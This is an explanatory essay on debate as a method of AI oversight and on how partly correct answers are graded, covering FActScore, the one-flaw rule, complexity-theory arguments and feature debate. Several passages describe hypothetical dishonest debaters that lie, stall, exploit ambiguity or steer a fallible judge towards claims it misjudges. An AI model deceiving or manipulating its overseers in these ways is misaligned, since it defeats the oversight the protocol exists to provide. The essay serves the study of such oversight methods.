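# Debate as AI oversight and the scoring of partly correct answers

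## What debate is and where a partly correct answer could be scored

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers the people overseeing them cannot check. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge decides who won, and this verdict is used as the training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI.

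Many answers to real questions are partly right. Graders usually give them a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of their claims that are true. A debate ends in a win or a loss, typically over one disputed point. Whether debate needs graded accuracy scores depends on what "partly right", "score" and "need" mean, since each has several meanings and the evidence differs between them.

### The rules of the game

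The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the whole exchange and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning.

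The judge follows plain-language instructions, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." After training, the developer can skip the debate by stopping at step 2 and taking the answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. At no point does anyone go through the beaches, the February weather or the case for Hawaii. The debaters follow one line of argument down to a contested claim, the single claim on which they disagree and which the judge can settle, and the verdict turns on it. (That one claim can stand in for a whole tree of arguments has a proof in an idealised setting.)

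Debate appeals to an overseer because some tasks are too hard for a person to supervise directly. The easiest tasks to supervise are those a person can demonstrate, such as labelling a photograph. Next are tasks a person cannot perform but can judge on sight, such as a simulated robot's backflip. The hardest are those where the answers have flaws too subtle for the person to find. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but the person may be unable to tell a real flaw from an invented one, so the objection may itself need to be challenged. In a debate, the systems keep answering each other until they reach a point the person can check. The paper compares this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good but can watch two strong players play on from it and count the score at the end.

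All of this depends on the paper's central claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to test in each setting.

### Four kinds of mixed answer

A mixed answer is neither wholly right nor wholly wrong. Most grading methods are designed for one kind, the composite answer, which makes some true claims and some false ones. Even a single sentence can be composite. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), people checked biographies written by ChatGPT and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

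An approximate answer is close to the right value but not equal to it. For example, an answer of 8,800 metres for the height of Mount Everest is about 50 metres too low. The answer is a single claim that is off by some amount, so it has no separate false part to remove.

An uncertain answer makes a claim that is only probable given the evidence, such as that a patient's rash is an allergic reaction. Until we know whether the claim is true, we should assess how much confidence the answer expresses. *Truthful AI* (2021), which proposes honesty standards for AI systems, would have evaluators judge whether a statement is "unacceptably likely to be false", which uses a threshold to turn a probability into a yes or no.

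A misleading answer consists of true claims that leave a false impression. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example of a Llama chat model's biography of "Dick Hanley", which says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man in American football, but a reader would not guess that the biography combines two people. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions among AI models, notes that a set of facts can also mislead once the caveats or counterevidence are lost. In such cases, readers infer more than the text strictly supports. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, accepts this as a limit of those methods.

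One answer can belong to several of these kinds at once. Medical advice often does.

### How averaging grades an answer

Min and colleagues introduced the claim-by-claim method that most work on long answers now follows. Their measure, FActScore, starts with a decomposition: a person or a model splits the text into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information. A checker then compares each fact with a chosen source, which was Wikipedia in the original study, and marks it as supported or not. For a text y and a source C,

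f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that C supports) ÷ (number of atomic facts in y).

A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answers. In the 2023 study, human checkers gave InstructGPT 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could use a search engine, 71.5%.

FActScore averages over facts because a single right-or-wrong grade loses information. Min and colleagues compare two biographies, one with 66.7% of its facts supported and one with 10.0%. Both score zero under a rule that requires every fact to be supported. An earlier alternative labeled whole sentences as having "partial support", but left annotators to decide what partial meant. FActScore instead marks each fact as supported or not, so partial scores come only from dividing the number of supported facts by the total.

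Three assumptions stand behind the formula, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the measure, restates them:

- whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate;
- every fact carries equal weight;
- the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions. Approximate and uncertain answers fit the first assumption poorly, since two checkers might disagree about whether "8,800 metres" is supported. FActScore misses misleading answers altogether. It gives the Dick Hanley biography 100%, because Wikipedia supports each fact on one man's page or the other's. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a harder test from summaries of books and television episodes. They had a model retell the same true events in a shuffled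 order, so that the story implied false causes, and then tested whether various measures scored the honest summary above the shuffled one. FActScore had an AUC-ROC of 50.45, where 50 is chance. The best method, a single overall judgement by GPT-4o mini, reached only 64.23.

Claim averaging grades a composite answer by the fraction of its claims that are true. For example, if answers A and B each make ten claims, and A has one false claim while B has four, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.6. An all-or-nothing grader would fail both. Averaging puts A well ahead, which seems right if the ten claims matter about equally.

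Suppose both answers are about a medicine. A's one false claim is the dose, and the dose it gives is fatal. B gives the right dose but gets the year of approval, the inventor, the first manufacturer and the colour of the tablets wrong. A still scores 0.9 and B 0.6, even though a patient who follows A may die and a patient who follows B will take the right dose. A's error is a material flaw because it changes whether anybody should accept the answer, while B's errors are slips because they don't.

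Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, took model-written paragraphs answering 6,733 queries and had a model falsify the most important piece of information in each, leaving the rest nearly untouched. On questions with one definite answer, the mean FActScore fell only from 82.58 to 76.63. A typical paragraph has about 22 claims, so any one false claim lowers the score by about 4.5 points, and the key answer counted for hardly more than any other detail. Some edits left contradictions, such as a paragraph that says Geronimo led the Sioux but later correctly mentions the Apache. A reader who noticed the contradiction might be less misled, but this doesn't change how little the key answer counted in the score.

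One remedy is to weight the claims. If the dose counts w times as much as each other claim, A scores 9/(w + 9) and B scores (w + 5)/(w + 9). With w = 1 these are the original 0.9 and 0.6, and B overtakes A when w exceeds 4. The ranking therefore depends on the chosen weight, and Wanner and colleagues say it isn't clear where such weights should come from. *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights facts by their relevance and salience. This is a reasonable start, but a fatal dose matters because of what happens to the patient, and salience may not reflect that.

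The other remedy is to fail any answer that gets a vital claim wrong. Wanner and colleagues tried this too, and on single-answer questions the rule flagged 89.53% of the falsified paragraphs but also 45.03% of the unaltered ones. Some of those unaltered paragraphs presumably did contain errors in vital claims. Even so, failing nearly half of ordinary answers brings grading much closer to the all-or-nothing rule that FActScore was designed to replace.

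The number of claims in an answer is somewhat arbitrary. *TriQua* (2026) points out that if a claim bundles several details together, one wrong year makes the whole claim count as wrong, whereas a finer split would give credit for the other details. If the grader is lenient, a coarse split can instead let a sentence pass as accurate despite an error. For this reason, *Averaging Bias* (2026), in a study of human accuracy labels, reanalyses sentences under the rule that every subclaim must have support. An answer can also raise its average with filler. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that VeriScore, a widely used successor to FActScore, gives credit for supported claims even when they are irrelevant or repeat one another. Filtering out the irrelevant claims lowered precision by 11 to 15 points on one set of prompts, for methods that produce long responses. Min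 and colleagues had warned that FActScore measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Training experiments support this warning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw shorter and less relevant answers when they used such scores as a reward, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, saw models give up coverage for precision.

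### Four places where a grade can enter a debate

A debate experiment can assign numbers at more than one point, and the small experiment in Irving and colleagues' paper shows all of them. It used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Two debaters saw the full image, and one had to name the true digit and the other a false one. They then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a neural network that saw nothing else, until it had six. The network computed a score for each digit, and the debater whose digit scored higher won. Given six random pixels and no debate, the network recognised 59.4% of the images. With debate, the honest side won on 88.9%. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance and won if the network guessed any wrong digit.

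The reference label is the experimenters' own record of the right answer. In MNIST it is the true digit, so an answer is either right or wrong. For answer A, the label could be 0.9, "incorrect", or a list of ten marks with one cross. In any form, the label is only as good as the process that produced it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that switching to a different grading model changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, a test with short answers. Irving and colleagues designed debate for situations where nobody knows the answer beforehand, so there is no reference label.

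A partly correct answer could next be scored in the judge's output. The MNIST network produced graded scores, which the rules then reduced to a winner. A human judge could give a bare verdict, a probability or a mark out of ten. The question put to the judge also matters. Suppose one debater offers A, the other offers B, and both answers are flawed. If the judge is told to pick the more useful and truthful one, they must compare the two and may end up counting errors privately. If the question is whether A is correct, a single proven error may be enough to reject it, and B would do no better on the same question.

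The debaters' reward could also be made finer than the win or loss of the basic game, and Irving and colleagues discuss two reasons to do so. The first is to offset an advantage from moving first. In Go, the second player gets 6.5 extra points for this purpose, and debate could make a similar correction if judges produced smooth scores, although the researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to ask for them. The second is to discourage gambling. Under a win-or-loss rule, a losing debater has nothing more to lose, so it may try something wild, such as a lie or a subtle argument with a small chance of proving important. If the judge could instead give Alice any score a between −1 and 1, with Bob getting −a, she would no longer gain from a move that made her expected result worse. The score a measures the margin of victory rather than accuracy, so an answer A with an accuracy of 0.9 might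 earn a positive score against B and a negative one against a flawless opponent.

The last place where a partly correct answer could be scored is the measure researchers use to rate the protocol, which was 88.9% for MNIST. This number is graded, but it averages over images that the judge got either right or wrong, so no single image earns partial credit. Researchers who study long answers can likewise count the answers that are wholly correct, or they can average the claim scores of all the answers. One of these measures can improve without the other improving.

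### Three senses of "need"

The claim that debate does not need graded scores may mean that honesty is the best strategy without them. In game theory, this is a statement about equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only their own. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Graded scores would be needed in this sense if, under win-or-loss rewards, some dishonest way of handling mixed answers did at least as well as an honest one.

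Whether training gets there is a separate question. The paper lists this as a separate hope and describes one way it could fail. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because there are none around, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. The MNIST result is not evidence either way, because the debaters there picked their pixels by searching through possible continuations of the game and learned nothing from one image to the next. Mixed answers add another worry. Suppose that every answer an early model can produce contains a false claim, and that the judge rejects any answer with a proven error. Going from four errors to one then doesn't change the reward. A judge who compared two answers, or graded them, would notice the improvement.

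Finally, researchers may need grades to find out what training has done, whatever reward they used. Suppose a model gave answers like B before training and gives answers like A afterwards. The count of wholly correct answers stays the same, and the claim average rises by 0.3. If the remaining error is the fatal dose, neither figure shows that the model has become more dangerous.

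## The argument that one contested claim is enough

The case for settling a debate on one claim comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues used it to work out what a weak judge could learn from two strong debaters if both played perfectly.

### A judge that returns one bit

In the proof, a computer program, H, replaces the human judge. H must run in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The question q has a yes-or-no answer. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no, and both have unlimited computing power. At the end, H reads the exchange and returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does.

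With no debaters, H can answer only the questions it can work out for itself. If Alice may make one statement, H can also handle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, because Alice can hand over the solution. Once Bob may reply, the answer is yes if Alice has a statement that survives every reply. More turns give longer chains of the same kind:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

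In words, Alice has an opening x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer x₂, and so on until the debate ends with H returning 1.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. According to a textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a formula of this form, with a polynomial number of turns and a suitable H. If the answer to q is yes, the formula is true, so Alice can win whatever Bob does. If the answer is no, the formula is false, so Bob can win whatever Alice does. Under optimal play, the debater with the right answer therefore wins.

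PSPACE is a very large class. It includes perfect play in Go with a cap on the number of moves, a problem that nobody expects a polynomial-time program to solve unaided. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trained systems to reach all of PSPACE. They infer from it that, in principle, a weak judge need not limit what debate can achieve.

The proof doesn't deal with partly correct answers, because the answer to q is yes or no and H returns one bit. A question such as "How many primes are there up to 20?" has to be turned into a claim that is true or false, such as "There are 9". The theorem shows that verdicts are enough for questions in that form, but not whether a page of medical advice can be put in that form.

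### Counting primes

In *Writeup*, an account of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give a small example. A dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20. There are 8 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). To support the total, the debater must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 9. The debater claims 5 primes up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. The 4 is right, so the honest debater ignores it and objects to the 5, because there are only 4 primes up to 10. The debate moves to that half, where the dishonest debater claims 2 primes from 6 to 10. There is only one, 7. A judge who could not have counted the primes in a long range can check this last claim in a few seconds.

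The dishonest debater can exploit the ambiguity of "between". If the range includes 5, the claim of 2 primes is true (5 and 7), but the debater has then counted 5 in both parts of the range, and the parts no longer support the total. The honest debater can therefore ask for a definition before choosing what to attack. In the example, the dishonest debater defines the range as "greater than 5 and at most 10", which makes the claim false.

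Suppose the dishonest debater had claimed that there are 15 primes up to 20. The counts claimed for the two halves would have to add up to 15, so at least one would be wrong, and the opponent could challenge that half in the same way. A range of 20 numbers shrinks to a single number after at most five halvings. The debater loses whether the claim is off by 7, as here, or by 1, as with 9. If we want to accept near misses, we have to put the tolerance into the claim, as in "there are between 7 and 10 primes", which is true.

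The method scales well. For primes up to a million, about 20 halvings narrow the dispute to a single number, and the judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. If Alice gives the right total and the right count at each step, Bob has no false claim to challenge. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to check a long computation with no random steps. Alice gives the result and the state at the halfway point, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they continue until they disagree about a single step.

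### Why one flaw has to be enough

In AI debate, a debater can defeat an opponent who has made several arguments by exposing a flaw in just one of them. This rule may seem odd, because in competitive debating between people, a speaker who leaves some of the other side's arguments unanswered is penalized. Irving and colleagues drop that penalty because short debates would otherwise be impossible. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, and each of those on another ten, which makes 1,000 claims at the bottom. A debate follows one branch and reaches only one of them. If the judge had to weigh a flaw in that claim against everything the opponent got right, somebody would have to present the other 999.

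The judge never examines those other claims, and accepts them because an opponent who wanted to win would have attacked a false one. This makes sense only if the judge assumes that at least one side is honest. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on the assumptions behind debate, describes this as strange behaviour to ask of a person. In the essay's own version of debate, the judge weighs each claim on its merits, even if the debaters don't dispute it. This greatly limits the essay's argument, which then covers only NP, the problems whose solutions the judge can check directly.

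Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much the judge has to read under the one-flaw rule. In their protocol, Alice writes out every step of a computation made of logic gates with two inputs each. Bob then names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only the location Bob gives, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a computation with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 43 bits for a trillion gates. Letting the judge choose at random what to read would save very little.

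A human judge may not follow the rule. Irving and colleagues describe a case where Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice proves the weaker one misleading. The judge should rule against Bob but may still believe him because of the moving point. Their remedy is to tell judges explicitly to follow the rule. But believing Bob isn't always a mistake, since he may well be right if the moving point supports his conclusion by itself.

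### Alaska against Bali

The debate between Alaska and Bali works without a score, even though no vacation is correct in the way a numerical answer can be, provided the judge can say which of any two destinations is better. Alice names a destination. If a better one exists, Bob names it and wins. Alice can therefore be sure of winning only if she names the best destination, and the judge compares only one pair, however many destinations there are.

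The judge only has to decide which answer is better, without giving Bali a score such as seven out of ten. Even if the judge did score the answers privately, doubling every score would leave the verdicts the same. The judge's preferences do have to be consistent, though. If the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali and Alaska to Hawaii, whoever answers second can always win.

Sometimes the judge can't rank the two answers. Alice may argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward her if she can defend this. Bob can respond by finding an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. The judge also compares only the debaters' opening answers. If Alice hears "Bali" and switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses even if Hawaii is the best of the three, because Bob's answer was already better than Alaska.

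Ranking suits partly correct answers better than a test of correctness. Every destination has drawbacks, so a judge who accepted only flawless answers would reject Alaska, Bali and Hawaii. Ranking them still lets the judge reward better answers.

### Two flawed answers about a medicine

The medicine answers A and B make ten claims each. A's one false claim is the fatal dose, and B's four are harmless slips.

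A skilled critic who attacks each answer separately defeats both, A on the dose and B on, say, the year of approval. The outcome doesn't depend on the claim averages of 0.9 and 0.6, but it also doesn't reflect the fact that only one answer is dangerous.

When the two answers compete in a debate, each debater exposes a flaw in the other's answer. Both should lose under the one-flaw rule, but the game is zero-sum, so one has to win and the judge must weigh the flaws. The judge easily picks B, because A's fatal dose is worse than B's wrong year. This is the right result for the patient, and it reverses the order that the claim average gives. It happens because each debater has a reason to attack the worst flaw it can find, so the judge compares the worst flaw in A with the worst flaw in B.

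The comparison works less well when the flaws are alike. Suppose A gets the dose right and its one error is the year of approval. A is then the better answer, with one error to B's four. But if each debater exposes one error, the judge sees one on each side and has no grounds for preferring A. A's defender could list all four of B's errors and ask the judge to count them. This takes a minute when the answers have ten claims, but for a hundred-page report the debate would spread over many branches and the judge would be adding up claims again, which debate was supposed to avoid.

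Barnes and colleagues argue that the judge's behaviour when both debaters lie "doesn't really matter", because optimal play is honest if honesty beats every dishonest strategy. This seems right as a statement about the equilibrium, since neither A nor B would appear there. But they add that a judge who rewards only complete honesty may make honesty hard to learn.

### Checking claims at random

The skilled critic always finds a flaw if there is one. Suppose instead that a critic does not know where the flaws are, picks three of the ten claims at random and exposes any that are false. There are 120 ways to choose three claims from ten. A has nine true claims, and 84 of the choices contain only true ones, so the critic misses A's one false claim with probability 84/120 = 0.7. B has six true claims, and 20 of the choices contain only true ones, so the critic misses all four of B's false claims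 with probability 20/120 = 1/6.

Each verdict is still pass or fail, but over many debates A earns far more than B. The size of the gap depends on how many claims the critic checks:

| Claims checked at random | Chance that A passes | Chance that B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When one sampled claim is checked, an answer's chance of passing equals the share of its claims that are true. A training process that used this verdict as its reward would, on average, reward each answer by that share, although nobody had assigned that score. It would therefore have the main defect of averaging, which is that A does better than B even though A's error is the fatal one.

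Real critics fall somewhere between these extremes. If a weak critic misses flaws almost at random, debate will reward partial accuracy early in training, and this reward will fade as the critic improves and begins to catch every flawed answer. That would ease the worry that an all-or-nothing judge gives a poor model no reason to make fewer mistakes. A reader of the Barnes and colleagues write-up made a similar point in reply, arguing that if both debaters lie, the more blatant liar tends to get caught sooner, which pushes training in the right direction. The reader added that much depends on how far judges reward corrections of irrelevant points, because a debater caught in an error will start to argue that the error doesn't matter.

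### What the argument assumes

For one contested claim to settle the fate of a whole answer, five things have to be true:

- the answer stands only if every claim in it stands;
- a flawless answer is available;
- the debaters find the flaws;
- the judge decides the last claim correctly;
- any flaw counts as material.

Many conclusions still hold when one of their supporting claims is false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the usual rule, under which all the subclaims must be true, with a majority vote. In its example, a researcher's assumption is justified if most of the published papers in the field support it. Say there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 support the assumption. If Bob proves that one of the 66 doesn't, the remaining 65 are still a majority, but the usual rule would reject the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest that a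 debater could summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work perfectly when the pieces of evidence combine by something as simple as addition, and are unsure about other cases. Claims that are only probable are a further problem, because evidence can be weak without being false.

An answer can also be wrong even when every claim in it is true. The "Dick Hanley" biography combines the lives of two men but contains no false fact for a critic to expose. According to a reply to *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, debate needs a decomposition in which the judge can check each claim at the bottom and each step from subclaims to conclusion, and never accepts a wrong conclusion from correct subclaims. The biography breaks this requirement through its unstated assumption that all the facts concern the same man. The rules from Barnes and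 colleagues let a debater object to an argument's structure as well as its claims, so a critic that noticed this assumption could attack it.

One of the two answers to a yes-or-no question is always right, but debaters may be unable to produce a long answer without an error. If each claim is true with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a paragraph of 22 claims is free of error about 80% of the time and a report of 200 claims about 13% of the time. A judge who rejects every answer with a proven error would then reject most of the good reports along with the bad ones. Debaters could respond by claiming less, and an answer with one safe claim would be very hard to beat on errors alone. Researchers found the same pull towards short answers with FActScore. Comparing answers would counter it if the judge treated an omission as a reason to prefer the fuller answer. Irving and colleagues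 also want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it, but they warn that the best strategy could become arguing that nobody can know anything.

In the 2018 proof, Bob has unlimited computing power, so he always knows which subclaim is false. Li and colleagues point out that finding the false subclaim may be much harder than writing the subclaims was. A critic who has to guess does badly when a single false claim makes the whole answer wrong. If an answer has 100 claims that must all be true and one is false, a random pick finds it 1 time in 100, and it takes about 69 separate debates to have an even chance of catching it. In the example with 99 papers, a false conclusion requires at least 17 of Alice's 66 papers to fail, so one random pick exposes her about a quarter of the time. Some errors can't be found by either debater however long they look, and then the flawed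 answer stands.

The proof also treats the judge as limited but free of error. If the judge gets the last claim wrong, the whole verdict is wrong, because it depends only on that claim. A low average error rate doesn't prevent this, since a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards claims that this judge gets wrong. The MNIST experiment gives a small example. The judge network's mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits when it saw random pixels, but successful lies in the debates were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues partly attribute this to their rules, which let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater could not point to a gap where an 8 would have ink.

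Irving and colleagues expect that once a judge's ability passes some threshold, only the debaters' capacity limits debate, but they leave open whether people pass it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, traces a similar idea to a 2019 paper by Irving and Amanda Askell, in which debate helps a judge only above a minimum level of capability. The judge need not fully understand the last claim in a debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which narrows to whether one statement follows from three others about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A person who knows some mathematics but has never met these terms might still see that it follows.

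The remaining assumption is that any flaw affects the answer. Suppose Alice correctly says that there are 8 primes up to 20, but supports this with 5 up to 10 and 3 from 11 to 20. Both counts are off by one, but the errors cancel. Bob can win by challenging either count. The same thing happens in the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues if Alice gets one gate wrong without affecting the final output. Neither case contradicts the theorems, because a perfect debater would make no mistakes. Trained systems will make them, and a strict judge will then reject correct answers.

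The rules that Barnes and colleagues tested could avoid this problem by letting a debater concede an objection. The objection then becomes part of the debater's own argument, and the debate continues on one that the debater disputes. B's defender could accept the correction to the year and keep defending the dose. Barnes and colleagues were unsure how much a judge should count a concession against the debater. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes changing the reward as well, so that a debater gains 1 point for each reply that seems decisive and loses 2 whenever the other side defeats one of the debater's statements. A debater would then lose fewer points by conceding than by defending one lie with another, though the essay's author later admitted giving little argument for this scheme.

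Debaters can also argue about whether a flaw matters. A judge can accept or reject the claim "The wrong tablet colour is a reason to reject this answer" without giving the answer a graded accuracy score. The judge does have to know what the answer is for. The colour matters to a nurse trying to identify a loose tablet, but a patient who already has the right box can ignore it.

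## Claims that are true to a degree or only probable

A count of primes is either right or wrong, so a debate about one can always be narrowed to a false statement that the judge can reject. Other claims are true to a degree or only probable. "Mount Everest is 8,800 metres high" is nearly right, and the evidence may make it 70% likely that a rash is an allergic reaction. A critic who shows that the height is slightly off, or that the diagnosis isn't certain, has given the judge little reason to reject the claim.

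### Answers at a distance from the truth

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of debate that allows for partly correct answers. Each answer has a deviation, a number that is 0 for the true answer and larger for worse ones. If the question is where to eat, a restaurant's deviation could be how dissatisfied the diner would be there. If an answer can only be right or wrong, the deviation is 0 or 1. The debate's error is the deviation of the winning answer when both debaters play as well as possible.

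Most of their results concern a simple version called feature debate, which generalises the MNIST experiment. The world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, like the brightness of a pixel. The question asks for the value of some function f of these features, also between 0 and 1. It can take the form "Is Y true?", "How likely is Y to be true?" or "To what degree is Y true?" The deviation of an answer a is the distance |f − a|. The debate then runs as follows:

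1. Alice and Bob see the whole world and the question, and simultaneously give answers a₁ and a₂.
2. They take turns revealing one feature at a time, N each, with the first speaker drawn at random. They can't lie about a feature, because the judge could check it.
3. The judge begins with the right probabilities for every possible world, updates them on each revealed feature, and ends with an estimate f̂, the average value of f over the worlds that remain possible.
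4. Alice receives u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and Bob receives −u₁.

Suppose Alice answers 0.6, Bob answers 0.9, and the judge's final estimate is f̂ = 0.7. Alice is 0.1 from the estimate and Bob is 0.2 from it, so Alice receives 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and Bob loses 0.1. Because the payoff depends on distance from the judge's estimate, Bob loses even if the true value is 0.9 and his answer is exactly right. In that case the debate's error, measured from Alice's winning answer, is 0.3.

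The debater with the higher answer wants to push the estimate f̂ up, and the other wants to push it down. Whoever argues last has an advantage, so the final estimate can depend on the order. Suppose it is 0.5 when the debater pushing down argues last and 0.8 when the other does. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are then exactly those from 0.5 to 0.8, all equally good on average. If the truth is 0.8, a debater loses nothing by answering 0.5. Even if the truth is in the middle of the interval, an optimal answer can miss it by 0.15. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest swapping the order of the debaters as a practical check. If this changes their rewards a lot, the outcome of the debate probably doesn't track the truth.

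The optimal answers in this model would be the same if the judge declared the closer answer the winner instead of giving a graded payoff. A debater who answers between 0.5 and 0.8 wins whenever they argue last, because they can pull the estimate to their own end of the interval. They are therefore guaranteed to win at least half the debates. A debater who answers 0.9 loses to an answer of 0.8, whoever argues last.

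The number could still help with training. If the estimate is 0.7 and Bob answers 0.6, Alice loses whether she says 0.2 or 0.5. Under the graded payoff, moving from 0.2 to 0.5 raises her reward from −0.4 to −0.1.

### When debate gets the degree wrong

If f depends on no more than N features, the debate's error is zero, because either debater can reveal every relevant feature alone. If f depends on even one more feature, the worst-case error is 1, the largest possible, for some questions, and the average error is 1/2 for some.

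Suppose all four bolts on a bracket are sound, and Alice and Bob have three turns each to debate whether they are. Alice shows that three are sound, and Bob spends his turns on something irrelevant. If the judge thinks each bolt has an even chance of being sound, the estimate ends at 0.5, although the truth is 1. If the judge expects almost every bolt to be faulty, it ends close to 0. The order of the debaters makes no difference, so the swapping check would not detect the failure.

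This result understates how well ordinary debate can work. In the usual game, Alice would claim that all four bolts are sound, and Bob would have to name a faulty one. Debaters in feature debate can't make general claims like Alice's and can only point to single features. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge this limitation and consider such claims critical to debate's success.

Their other two failures are more troubling for ordinary debate. One involves questions where every new fact can reverse the answer, such as whether the number of faulty bolts is odd. If each bolt has an even chance of being faulty, the judge stays at 0.5 until someone reveals the last one. If faults are rare, the judge is confident after every turn but switches between "even" and "odd" each time a debater reveals another fault. The other failure is stalling, where a debater raises an unlikely problem that has an equally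 unlikely solution, and the opponent has to use a turn to explain the solution. For example, the passport objection to Bali forces Bob to use his turn to mention the expedited service. If the explanation takes several turns, a dishonest debater can stall until the debate ends.

The model gives better results when the evidence consists of independent pieces, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each piece then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Suppose the odds that a rash is an allergic reaction start at 1 to 1. Three findings in favour multiply the odds by 8, 4 and 2, and two findings against divide them by 4 and 2. Each debater may present two findings. The debater in favour presents the two strongest, the other presents both findings against, and the odds end at 32 to 8, or 80%. That is the only optimal answer, whoever speaks first. All five findings together would give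 8 to 1, or about 89%, so leaving out the third finding in favour lowers the answer by about 9 points.

The judge in this debate has to add up the evidence, which is possible because the pieces are independent. A single flaw doesn't decide the outcome, as it would if every subclaim had to be true.

Kovařík and Carey also prove a result for questions where some features matter much less than others. If the first feature can change the answer by at most a half, the second by at most a quarter, and so on, and each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, then the error is at most 1/8 after 9 rounds and 1/32 after 25. Debate can get close to the right value here without settling every detail. But the designer has to know beforehand that the later features matter little, which isn't true when a long answer contains a fatal dose in the middle.

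A bare verdict can also identify the side that merely has more evidence. In an example from Heckett and Conitzer's *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025), a politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage mostly coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 rises, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other. Each economist may present four, and the politician has time only to check that they are genuine. Both economists can easily find four, so the politician can't tell from the number presented which side has more evidence.

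Suppose the politician first announces a random ranking of all possible sets of four cases, and then sides with whoever presents the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 cases has 35,960 sets to choose from and the economist with 8 has 70, so the first wins about 99.8% of the time. With 22 cases against 18, the better-supported side would win only about 71% of the time. A side's chance of winning therefore rises with the number of cases supporting it, even though the politician never gives either side a score. This works if every case counts the same and the politician can check each one, but it would not help where one strong study should outweigh ten weak ones.

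### One debate for each dimension

Most mixed answers have to be measured on more than one dimension. Kovařík and Carey remark in passing that any debate about a question with n dimensions can be reduced to n debates with one dimension each. For the medicine answers A and B, this would mean one debate about the dose, another about the year of approval, and so on. Ten debates would give the judge ten results for each answer, but a patient choosing between A and B also needs to know how much the dose matters compared with the tablet colour, and the results don't include that.

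Training can sometimes work without weighting the questions by importance. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of the ten rewards, with all weights positive. If a debater can choose each of the ten answers freely, the best strategy is to give the best answer to each question, whatever the weights are. The weights matter when the debater can't get everything right, which is usual early in training, when every answer contains errors. For example, if all ten debates counted equally, a debater with time to check either the dose or four minor details would check the details.

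The weights could instead go into the question, with the debaters arguing over "How much would this answer help the patient?", which has one dimension. In feature debate, however, the judge knows the function f exactly and lacks only the features, so the judge would already have to know how a wrong dose compares with a wrong year. The reduction to n debates is useful for checking facts, but it doesn't determine the weights.

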